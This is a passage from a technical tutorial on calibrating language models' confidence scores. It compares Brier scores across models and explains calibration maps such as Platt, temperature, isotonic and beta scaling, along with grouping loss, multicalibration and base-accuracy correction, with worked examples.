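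In one of the experiments with unusual ranges, the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, but the models kept giving numbers near 100. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's scores covered only 3% of the range. Software that converted a score of 90 on this scale would record (90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.75, although the 90 may have represented the usual 90% confidence.

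On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's scores were clearly outside the range. Models seem to reuse familiar percentages instead of working out what each position on a new scale means, so changing the ends of the scale is a poor way to get more varied scores.

### Scores of 25% on "unknowable" questions

ConfidenceBench does include questions that should produce low confidence scores. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts they considered unknowable to anyone who wasn't there. One question in the last category is about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Every question has four options, and each model answered the full set three times.

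The next table gives the Brier scores for nine of the 15 models and for one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column gives the Brier score each would have got by always using their overall accuracy as the confidence score.

| Respondent | Correct | Brier score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
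| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence scores added more information. The volunteer's scores added the most. Five models did worse than the benchmark's random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still did better than if they had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy, so their confidence scores were of some use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores, if taken as probabilities, did worse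 than its overall accuracy would have if used for every answer.

More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. The score at high effort was 0.121, which is too close to the standard setting's to tell them apart, because both scores varied by 0.006 to 0.010 between runs.

On the unknowable questions, models often stated exactly 25%, the value of a blind guess among four options. The prompt encouraged this by defining 25 as guessing at random and 50 as a coin flip. But several of the better models were right far more than a quarter of the time, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as underconfidence.

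Another explanation is that the questions weren't entirely unknowable. If a question gives no clue to its answer and the correct option is equally likely to be in any position, no way of choosing can be right more than 25% of the time in the long run. A model that does better must have found some clue, perhaps by knowing what colour Madrid's kiosks usually are or noticing that the wrong options looked invented. The volunteer got only 28% right, which suggests that any clues weren't obvious to someone with a minute to search.

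Luck could account for part of the excess. With 50 questions, a random guesser has a reasonable chance of getting as many as 18 right, or 36%. Running the same questions three times does little to rule out luck if the model picks the same options each time. If the clues were real, a stated 25% was too low as a probability but still correctly indicated that the model had no direct knowledge of the answer.

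### What a stated 0.5 means

A stated 0.5 can mean that the answer has an even chance of being right, or it can stand for "I don't know". The two readings agree for a yes/no question but differ when there are more possible answers, because a blind guess is then right less than half the time.

The wording of the prompt can settle which reading applies. The ConfidenceBench prompt defines 50 as a coin flip. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues told the models to give every option a probability and make the probabilities add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 leaves exactly 0.5 for the other options. Dai and Wang's prompt defined only the ends of the scale, as "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". Under that wording, a model could reasonably give 0 to a blind guess with a 25% chance of being right, and 50 to an answer in which it has moderate confidence.

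Grading a model's answers can show what a score of 0.5 means. If the model is right on about half of the four-option questions it scores at 0.5, the score works as a probability, but if it is right on about a quarter, the score means "I don't know". It is difficult to collect enough answers at each score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's three most common scores covered 91.5% of its 1,000 MMLU answers, leaving 85 answers for its other 15 scores, or about six for each.

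Measuring accuracy to the same precision also takes more graded answers for middle scores than for high ones, because outcomes vary most when the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points either way takes about 140 graded answers if the true rate is 90%, but about 385 if it is 50%.

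## How is a raw score converted into a probability?

The simplest conversion replaces each raw score with the share of graded answers that were correct at that score. In the earlier set of 100 answers, 45 of the 60 with a score of 0.9 were correct, as were 14 of the 40 with a score of 0.3. So 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.3 becomes 0.35, which lowers the Brier score from 0.218 to about 0.204. This kind of function, fitted on graded answers and then applied to new scores, is called a *calibration map*.

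The improvement of 0.0145 is too high because the map was fitted and tested on the same 100 answers. The chance correction described earlier, 0.0042, is subtracted twice, once because the raw scores are probably better than they looked and once because the new values of 0.75 and 0.35 are themselves slightly off. The expected gain on new answers from the same source is therefore about 0.0145 − 2 × 0.0042 = 0.006, less than half the measured improvement.

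### Collecting, fitting and testing

The graded answers should come from a random sample of the questions the system will receive, answered and scored with the same model version, prompt and scoring method that will be used later. All the maps below rely on an assumption stated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), that the fitting data and the later data come from the same distribution, so a map can fail on new kinds of question.

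Ma and colleagues found that just 50 graded answers substantially reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems. Fewer were enough on GSMHard because the model is usually wrong there, whereas a small random sample of easier problems contains few confident mistakes. When grading is expensive, Ma and colleagues suggest including extra wrong answers in the sample. The map will then give probabilities that are too low unless the answers are weighted back to their natural proportions.

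The next step is to fit the map on one part of the answers and test it on another. Repeated answers to the same question belong in the same part, since they tend to be right or wrong together. When answers are scarce, *cross-fitting* uses all of them for both fitting and testing. It divides them into five parts, fits the map on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a converted score from a map fitted without that answer.

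Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show how much the separate test matters. Unlike a chatbot, their model, Laya, picks from a list of options and gives each one a probability. They used 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by a language model, split them into four groups by type and number of options, and averaged the groups' ECEs. The average was 0.143 before any correction.

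| Map | ECE on the fitting answers | ECE when cross-fitted once | Average of ten cross-fits | Graded answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 80 |

The last column shows the number of answers needed to bring the error below 65% of its original value. Histogram binning and isotonic regression appeared perfectly calibrated on the answers used to fit them. The best method also depended on the split. Histogram binning did best on the first split, but Platt scaling did best on average. Random splits can also understate the error, because they put near-duplicate questions in both the fitting and test sets. When Khan and Misri instead tested each of seven question sets with temperatures fitted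 on the other six, the error was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random splits.

ECE alone is a poor measure of a map from scores to probabilities, because a map that assigned every answer the model's overall accuracy would have an ECE close to zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares maps by how much they improve the Brier score on test answers.

A converted score also needs a range. For the binned values, the Wilson intervals given earlier apply, such as 63% to 84% for 0.75. For the other maps, a common method is the *bootstrap*, which refits the map several hundred times, each time on answers drawn at random from the fitting set with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how much the map depends on which answers happened to be graded. In Khan and Misri's largest correction, based on 270 questions, the fitted temperature had a 95% interval of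 3.59 to 4.54. For a group of 25 questions, the interval was 0.20 to 0.88, which includes both drastic and mild corrections.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning is the method from the opening example, extended to scores that take many values. It sorts the scores into bins and converts every score in a bin to

correct answers in the bin / all answers in the bin.

Histogram binning treats accuracy as constant within a bin but assumes nothing about how accuracy in one bin relates to accuracy in another. The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of answers. When the score is the model's own stated confidence, each common value can have its own bin.

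Small bins are the main weakness, since a few lucky answers can change their values a lot. Converted scores also jump at the bin edges, and a higher bin can have a lower probability than the one below it. An empty bin has no accuracy, so the software in *CalArena* gives it the base accuracy.

Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. Its only assumption about shape is that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Among all functions m with that property, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors,

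Σ (yᵢ − m(sᵢ))²,

where sᵢ and yᵢ are again the score and the outcome of answer i. The algorithm, called *pool adjacent violators*, is short. Suppose a system gets 6 of 10 answers right at a score of 0.5, 4 of 10 at 0.6, 7 of 10 at 0.7 and 9 of 10 at 0.8. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40% between the first two, so the algorithm pools them into one block with 10 of 20 correct. The blocks now run 50%, 70%, 90%, and it stops. Both 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.5.

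In the 100-answer example, accuracy already rises with the score, so isotonic regression gives the same 0.35 and 0.75 as binning. When nearly all the scores are different, it can produce many short steps that follow chance patterns, which is why it needed the most graded answers in the table above. Centred isotonic regression, a variant, removes most of the flat stretches by placing each block's accuracy at the block's average score and joining these points with straight lines.

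### Temperature, Platt and beta maps

The other three methods assume a curve and fit one, two or three numbers to it. They work with the logit of a score, the natural logarithm of its odds,

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)),

and convert back with the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The logit is 0 at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Software usually chooses the numbers that minimise the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the map gave to what actually happened.

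**Temperature scaling** divides the logit by a single number T:

sigmoid(logit(s) / T).

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score away from it. The method assumes that all the logits are wrong by the same factor, so a score of 0.5 must already be right. For the 100 answers, the best T is about 1.9. It changes 0.9 to 0.76, close to the observed 0.75, but it changes 0.3 to 0.39, above the observed 0.35, because the same T is used for both groups.

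Guo and colleagues introduced the name and found the method surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers. These classifiers give every option a probability. The method raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A high T therefore pulls the scores towards an equal share for each option, not towards 0.5. With T = 2, a single score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. If 0.9 is instead the top probability among four options and the other three are equal, it becomes 0.63.

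The single-score version cannot repair a common fault of small models, as Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved. If every score is above 0.5, then every converted score stays above 0.5, whatever the temperature. A model that is right less than half the time will therefore keep an ECE of more than

0.5 − accuracy.

Shen collected stated confidence from eleven Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 22 pairs of model and question set. Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions from each set and tested them on the remaining 1,271 and 617. In eight pairs, the best temperature was 100, the highest allowed, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.507. Their ECE after scaling was 0.002 to 0.030 above the limit in the formula. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B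 answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its limit was 0.276. Its ECE after scaling was 0.283.

**Platt scaling** adds the missing freedom, a shift:

sigmoid(a × logit(s) + b).

In the same study, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687 on science questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, where the scores were already close to the model's accuracy and the ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033. In the published results, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six pairs, mostly by small margins, although Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout.

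For the 100 answers, two points determine the two numbers exactly:

sigmoid(0.564 × logit(s) − 0.141).

This gives 0.75 for a score of 0.9 and 0.35 for a score of 0.3. The curve is correct if the logits of the scores for correct answers and for wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with different centres but the same width. Dividing one bell curve by the other then cancels the squared terms, so the log-odds of a correct answer are a linear function of logit(s).

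Platt scaling can fail on small samples. If every correct answer in the fitting set happens to score higher than every wrong one, a steeper slope always fits better, and the map turns into a jump from 0 to 1. Khan and Misri saw slopes as large as 79,820 until they limited the size of each step in the fitting algorithm. Some software applies the formula to the score itself instead of its logit. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) show in *Beta calibration* that this version can't leave scores unchanged, so it makes already calibrated scores less accurate.

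**Beta calibration**, their alternative, gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

sigmoid(a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s) + c), with a and b at least 0.

The a ln(s) term changes fastest near 0 and the −b ln(1 − s) term changes fastest near 1, so the method can correct overconfidence in high scores without flattening low ones. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When a = b, it is Platt scaling on the logit, and when a = b = 1 and c = 0, it leaves every score unchanged. Any logistic regression program can fit it with ln(s) and −ln(1 − s) as inputs. If a or b comes out negative, Kull and colleagues suggest setting it to zero and fitting again. Estimating the third parameter requires a reasonable spread of scores, which models that repeat two or three values don't provide.

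### Which map works best on language models?

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared four of the maps on the stated confidence of two small models. It fitted each map on half the answers and tested it on the other half. The table gives the ECEs.

| Model and question set | Raw | Histogram | Isotonic | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
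| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-open | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-open | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling left errors of 0.25 to 0.30 on the first three rows, which is what the limit above would give for a model that is right 20% to 25% of the time. It did best on MMLU. Histogram binning made the MMLU scores worse, although it should be nearly exact with a large fitting set. Either the fitting set was small or the bins didn't suit the clustered scores.

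Results are similar for token probabilities. Ma and colleagues reduced the ECE of one model's P(True) scores on GSMHard from 0.634 to about 0.065 with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression. But isotonic regression raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's P(True) on GSM8K from 0.055 to 0.076, so it can worsen scores that are already nearly calibrated. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), temperature scaling was generally ineffective, while histogram binning and isotonic regression produced ECEs within 0.01 to 0.03 of Platt scaling's.

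*CalArena* is much larger, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, but it uses tabular and image data and includes no language models. On yes/no tasks, Platt scaling on the logit, beta calibration and a version of Platt scaling with a squared term had the best average Brier scores. Binning lowered ECE but often worsened the Brier score. For the older tabular models, no calibration method consistently improved on the raw scores.

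Platt scaling is a sensible default for a few dozen to a few hundred graded answers, with the raw accuracy at each common score shown beside the fitted probability as a check. Isotonic regression becomes a better option with many more answers, or when the plotted accuracies clearly don't follow the curve that Platt scaling assumes.

### A new score of 0.6

Suppose the system in the 100-answer example now gives an answer a score of 0.6, which it has never used before. The Platt map converts it to about 0.52. No graded answer had a score near 0.6, so this number comes from the two known points and the assumption that a straight line in logits connects them. Other maps fit the same 100 answers about equally well and give different results:

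| Map | Score 0.3 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Histogram binning, ten equal bins | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Isotonic regression in steps | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Beta calibration | 0.35 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.75 |

Histogram binning gives the base accuracy of 0.59 because the score's bin is empty. Isotonic regression gives 0.75 because Khan and Misri's code assigns every score above 0.3 the value of the next step up. Beta calibration has three parameters to fit but only two points, so infinitely many of its curves pass through both, with values from 0.47 to 0.61.

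Even if the Platt curve has the right shape, chance variation in the 100 grades leaves a 95% range of about 41% to 63% for the probability that an answer scored 0.6 is correct. A bootstrap would give roughly that range, but it would not test whether the curve has the right shape. Testing the curve near 0.6 requires graded answers with scores near 0.6.

### Scores of exactly 0 and 1

The logits of 0 and 1 are minus infinity and infinity, so temperature scaling would leave a score of 1 at 1 however often such answers were wrong. A single wrong answer with that score also makes the log loss infinite, so the fit breaks down. Software avoids this by *clipping*, which moves extreme scores slightly away from 0 or 1 before taking the logit.

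The converted probability therefore depends on where the software clips the score. In the Platt map above, a score of 1 becomes 0.92 if the software clips at 0.99, but 0.994 if it clips at 0.9999, as Khan and Misri's code does. They measured a similar effect from rounding. Laya's log stored probabilities to four decimals, so 99% of the questions with the most options had at least one option at exactly 0. The fitted temperature was 4.20 when those zeros were replaced with a billionth, 2.84 with a millionth, and 2.25 with 0.00005. The error after correction hardly changed, but someone who used the temperature to measure overconfidence would reach very different conclusions about how overconfident the model was. Storing the logits avoids this problem.

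Stated confidence is harder to correct, because the model actually wrote "100". In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers for which it stated 100. For a model like this, the safest conversion gives a score of 1 its own bin, so that 1 becomes 0.79, and uses a curve only for the other scores.

Binning and isotonic regression accept raw scores of 0 and 1, but they can also output probabilities of 0 and 1. If all five graded answers in a bin are correct, the bin's probability is 1. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each bin lowers that probability to 6/7, or about 0.86, which is a more reasonable estimate from five answers.

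### What a map can't change

A map is *strictly increasing* if a higher raw score always gives a higher converted score. Such a map keeps the answers in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change. For any threshold on the converted scores, some threshold on the raw scores selects the same answers.

Temperature scaling of a single score is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's pairs. But Ma and colleagues report a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct's P(True) on SVAMP, an easy set of arithmetic problems, and a negative slope reverses the order of the scores. The model got 94% of the problems right, so the fitting set may have held too few mistakes to determine the slope's sign.

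Isotonic regression never reverses the ranking of two answers, but it can give them the same score. In Shen's pairs, it reduced the number of distinct scores from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases.

Temperature scaling can also change the order of answers to different questions when it works on a full list of options. For example, with T = 2, a top probability of 0.58 on a two-option question becomes 0.54, while a top probability of 0.61 on a four-option question whose other options have 0.13 each becomes 0.42. The chosen option for each question stays the same.

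Any function of the score gives the same probability to all answers with the same score, so it can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. In the example, 60 answers have a score of 0.9, and 15 of them are wrong. The lowest Brier score a function can achieve over all 100 answers is 0.2035, which it reaches by assigning 0.75 to these 60 and 0.35 to the other 40. Identifying the 15 wrong answers requires other information, such as the question itself or a second kind of score.

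This limit is severe for small models. The AUROC of stated confidence in Shen's pairs ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, and its ECE was only 0.051 after Platt scaling. But its AUROC was 0.509, so its scores were almost no help in finding its mistakes.

### Converted scores on medical questions

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) reports the accuracy at each level of the converted score. The raw score was the probability a model gave to its chosen option letter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its answer a raw score above 0.99 on 68.9% of 2,816 English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were correct. Converting the scores with a temperature of about 8.7 reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.388 to 0.068, averaged over 20 random splits of the questions into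 a fitting half and a test half. The next table shows the results for one of the test halves.

| Average converted score | Correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 36.8% | 19 |
| 0.36 | 32.2% | 180 |
| 0.45 | 36.1% | 277 |
| 0.55 | 47.1% | 244 |
| 0.65 | 62.1% | 248 |
| 0.75 | 74.9% | 271 |
| 0.83 | 92.3% | 169 |

Answers with an average converted score of 0.75 were right 75% of the time, but those averaging 0.45 were right only 36% of the time, and those averaging 0.83 were right 92% of the time. Chance doesn't explain either gap, since both averages fall outside the Wilson intervals for accuracy, which are 31% to 42% and 87% to 95%. Accuracy rises more steeply than the converted scores do. A lower temperature would correct the top group's scores but worsen the overconfidence in the middle. A more flexible conversion, fitted on other questions, could correct both.

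Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model built for Arabic, had a lower ECE after scaling, 0.042 on 4,927 Arabic questions. But 98% of its converted scores in the test half fell into two groups, averaging 0.27 and 0.33. The model was right 24% of the time in the first group and 35% in the second, and its overall accuracy was 31%. The scores are fairly close to the model's actual accuracy, but they are almost the same for every answer.

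### Converting before combining

Errors in raw scores grow when software combines several models. If two models give the same answer with probabilities c₁ and c₂, and their evidence is independent, the combined probability is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

Two raw scores of 0.9 combine to 0.988. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.75 probability of being correct, the combined result should be 0.90, so the raw scores give odds nine times too high.

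In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) put each model's raw score through its own beta calibration map before combining the scores of pairs of models that had exchanged arguments. They fitted the maps on one set of graded answers and chose the settings for the combination on another. The combined scores were still overconfident, because models that have read each other's reasoning don't provide independent evidence. Multiplying the combined log-odds by a fitted number between 0 and 1 improved both ECE and the Brier score without changing the order of the answers. For example, if two models each give an answer 0.75 and their combined score is 0.90, a multiplier of 0.5 brings it back to 0.75, which is the right value if the second model adds nothing new.

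## Does the same score mean the same thing for every question?

A calibrated score can still be too high for one kind of answer and too low for another. Calibration requires only that a score match the average accuracy of all the answers that share it, so opposite errors can cancel. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example in Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions about computer security. Answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average score of 0.761, and 74.7% of them were correct. Among those where several options were plausible according to the model's written reasoning, only 50.0% were correct, although the average score was 0.756. Of the rest, 90.6% were correct, with an average score of 0.764.

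The published figures imply that 17 of 34 answers were correct in the first group and 48 of 53 in the second. The Wilson intervals are 34% to 66% and 80% to 96%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But Fedorova and colleagues chose this case from 39 topics to illustrate the problem, so most gaps are probably smaller.

### Grouping loss

*Grouping loss* is the part of the Brier score that comes from giving the same score to answers with different chances of being correct. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score into three parts:

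Brier score = mapping error + grouping loss + outcome noise.

Mapping error is the calibration error from Murphy's formula, and a calibration map can remove it. Grouping loss is the average squared difference between each answer's chance of being correct, given everything known about it, and the accuracy of all answers with the same score. Outcome noise is the error that would remain even if every answer's score equaled its chance of being correct.

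In an example from Dey and colleagues, a system is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. If it scores every answer at 0.9, its Brier score is 0.17. Changing every score to 0.8 lowers the Brier score to 0.16 and the calibration error to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because someone who could recognise the time questions would score those answers at 0 and the others at 1. No calibration map can do this, because it gives answers with the same original score the same new score.

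For the 87 computer-security answers, using each group's accuracy as the confidence score for its answers would lower the Brier score from 0.189 to 0.150. The grouping loss is therefore at least about 0.04, and other features of the answers might reveal more of it.

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also better for famous people than for obscure ones.

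Yet the estimated grouping loss for Mistral's birth dates was only about 0.001 on the usual Brier scale. This estimate is a lower bound, and averaging over all answers gives little weight to small groups, so a small value doesn't rule out large errors for a particular nationality.

### Correcting one group at a time

*Multicalibration* is calibration within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall:

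P(Y = 1 | S = s, the answer is in group g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use questions about state capitals and requests for academic citations to show why scores need to be calibrated within groups of questions. A system could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations but still be calibrated overall. The groups can overlap, so one question might count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level".

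The basic algorithm works on graded answers:

1. Round the scores to a fixed grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on.
2. For each combination of group and score, calculate the gap between the score and the accuracy, square it, and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and replace its score with its accuracy.
4. Round again and repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance, which is looser for smaller groups.

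We can try this on the 60 answers from the earlier example whose score of 0.9 became 0.75. Suppose 20 of them are about law, with 11 correct, and the other 40 are about other subjects, with 34 correct. The law answers have an accuracy of 0.55, so their result in step 2 is 0.20 × 0.20² = 0.008. The others have an accuracy of 0.85, so their result is 0.40 × 0.10² = 0.004. The algorithm first lowers the law score to 0.55 and then raises the other score to 0.85. The Brier score for all 100 answers falls by the sum of the two results, from 0.2035 to 0.1915.

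If groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another. Lowering the scores of law answers also changes the average for long questions, some of which are about law. The algorithm still stops because each correction reduces the average squared error on the graded answers (apart from small rounding effects), and that error can't fall below zero.

Fedorova and colleagues tested this approach on Qwen3-8B, using P(True) as the raw score. They formed groups by topic and by ten yes/no questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected itself. The table gives Brier scores on new answers. The second row, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score for a constant confidence equal to the base accuracy.

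| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw P(True) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Base accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One map for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

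On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using one map for all answers barely improved on a constant score, so P(True) had almost no useful information about which answers were correct. Most of the improvement came from grouping answers by topic and reasoning, so the corrected score on these two sets is closer to a new predictor based on those features than to a recalibrated P(True).

Correction by topic also reduced the root-mean-square gap between score and accuracy in the worst PopQA topic, from 66 points with one map to 30 points.

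To use reasoning groups, a developer has to assign each new answer to its groups. Fedorova and colleagues did this by having Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model than the one being checked, answer the ten questions. They also tried groups based only on the length of the reasoning and how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps" or "however". Adding these simpler groups to the topic groups gave about 60% of the extra improvement on three question sets and about 20% on PopQA. Both methods require access to the reasoning text.

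Overfitting is another drawback. Detommaso and colleagues tested four older models, including Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-base, on six question sets. The basic algorithm did worse than a single map on all six, probably because some combinations of group and score contained very few graded answers. They then changed the algorithm to correct all scores above or below a value together, use a Platt-style curve instead of a constant for each correction, and stop when the error on a separate set of answers no longer fell or the next group was too small. This version beat a single map on five of the six sets, but by no more than about 0.005 in Brier score.

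Chen and colleagues instead used a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups based on the model's internal representation of each question, then fitted a separate isotonic map for each group. This gave a lower Brier score than a single isotonic map for all questions in all 17 combinations of model, scoring method and fact type. The reductions ranged from 0.0002 to 0.037 on the usual scale. Overall calibration error rose slightly in 13 of the 17 combinations, and the method had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions.

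### Which group should a single answer belong to?

A computer-security answer with a score of 0.76 might have a 75% chance of being correct when grouped with other answers on its topic, but a 50% chance when grouped with answers whose reasoning wavered between two options. Both figures can be accurate for their groups. This is the reference-class problem from the rain forecasts, and more data can't fully settle it because the narrowest possible group contains only the answer itself, so its accuracy is either 0 or 1.

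A useful group of questions has to be recognisable before anyone knows whether the model's answers are correct. "Questions the model gets wrong" would separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly, but nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to that group until its answer has been graded. The group's accuracy must also differ from the wider group's at the same score, and there must be enough graded answers to show the difference.

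The last requirement limits how small the groups can be. In the law example, 11 correct answers out of 20 give a Wilson interval of 34% to 74%, about twice as wide as the 63% to 84% for all 60 answers. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% at one score takes 86 graded answers. Doing this separately for ten topics takes 860, or 8,600 if only one answer in ten has that score.

Unnecessary groups also make the probabilities worse. If the 60 answers had the same chance of being correct in every group, each extra group would add about 0.002 to the Brier score on new answers, because accuracy estimated from fewer answers is noisier. Splitting the answers into ten arbitrary groups would add about 0.017, more than the 0.0145 improvement that the original conversion appeared to give. For the law split, the measured improvement of 0.012 shrinks to an expected improvement of about 0.008 on new answers.

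A common compromise is to combine a small group's accuracy with that of the larger group around it:

(correct answers in the group + m × accuracy of the larger group) / (answers in the group + m).

Here m is the weight given to the larger group, measured in number of answers. With m = 20, the estimate for the law answers is (11 + 20 × 0.75) / 40 = 0.65, between their own 0.55 and the overall 0.75. As the smaller group grows, its own results count for more. You can choose m by testing different values on separate answers.

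### Correcting for a new base accuracy

A map from scores to probabilities that was fitted on one set of questions can be wrong for another set if the model's accuracy is different there. If the scores of correct answers are distributed the same way in both sets, and so are the scores of wrong answers, the only new information we need to correct the map is the model's overall accuracy on the second set.

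Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is correct:

odds of correct given s = base odds × P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong).

The base odds are the base accuracy converted to odds. The fraction on the right compares how common the score is among correct answers and among wrong ones. If that fraction is the same for the new questions, only the base odds change, so

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds).

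The base accuracy for the 100 answers was 59%, which gives base odds of 59/41, or about 1.44. If the base accuracy falls to 30%, the base odds become 30/70, or about 0.43, and the ratio of new to old odds is about 0.298. A converted score of 0.75 has odds of 3, and multiplying them by this ratio gives about 0.89, or a probability of 0.47. The same calculation changes a converted score of 0.35 to about 0.14.

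We can check the result by counting. Of the 59 correct answers, 45 had a raw score of 0.9, and 15 of the 41 wrong answers had the same score. In a new set with 30 correct and 70 wrong answers, the same proportions give about 22.9 correct and 25.6 wrong answers at 0.9. The accuracy of the answers scored 0.9 in the new set is 22.9 / 48.5 = 0.47.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction for medical predictions when a disease is more or less common in the clinic than in the data used to build the model. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds the same amount to every logit, so in Platt scaling only the shift b changes. The correction must start from converted probabilities because raw scores give the wrong odds.

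### When the base-accuracy correction fails

The assumption is that the share of correct answers may change, but the distribution of scores within correct answers and within wrong answers stays the same. Statisticians call this *label shift*. Flores and colleagues note that it suits cases in which an underlying condition produces the observed features, as a disease produces symptoms. It is less natural for language models, because an answer's correctness doesn't produce its score, and the question's difficulty can affect both.

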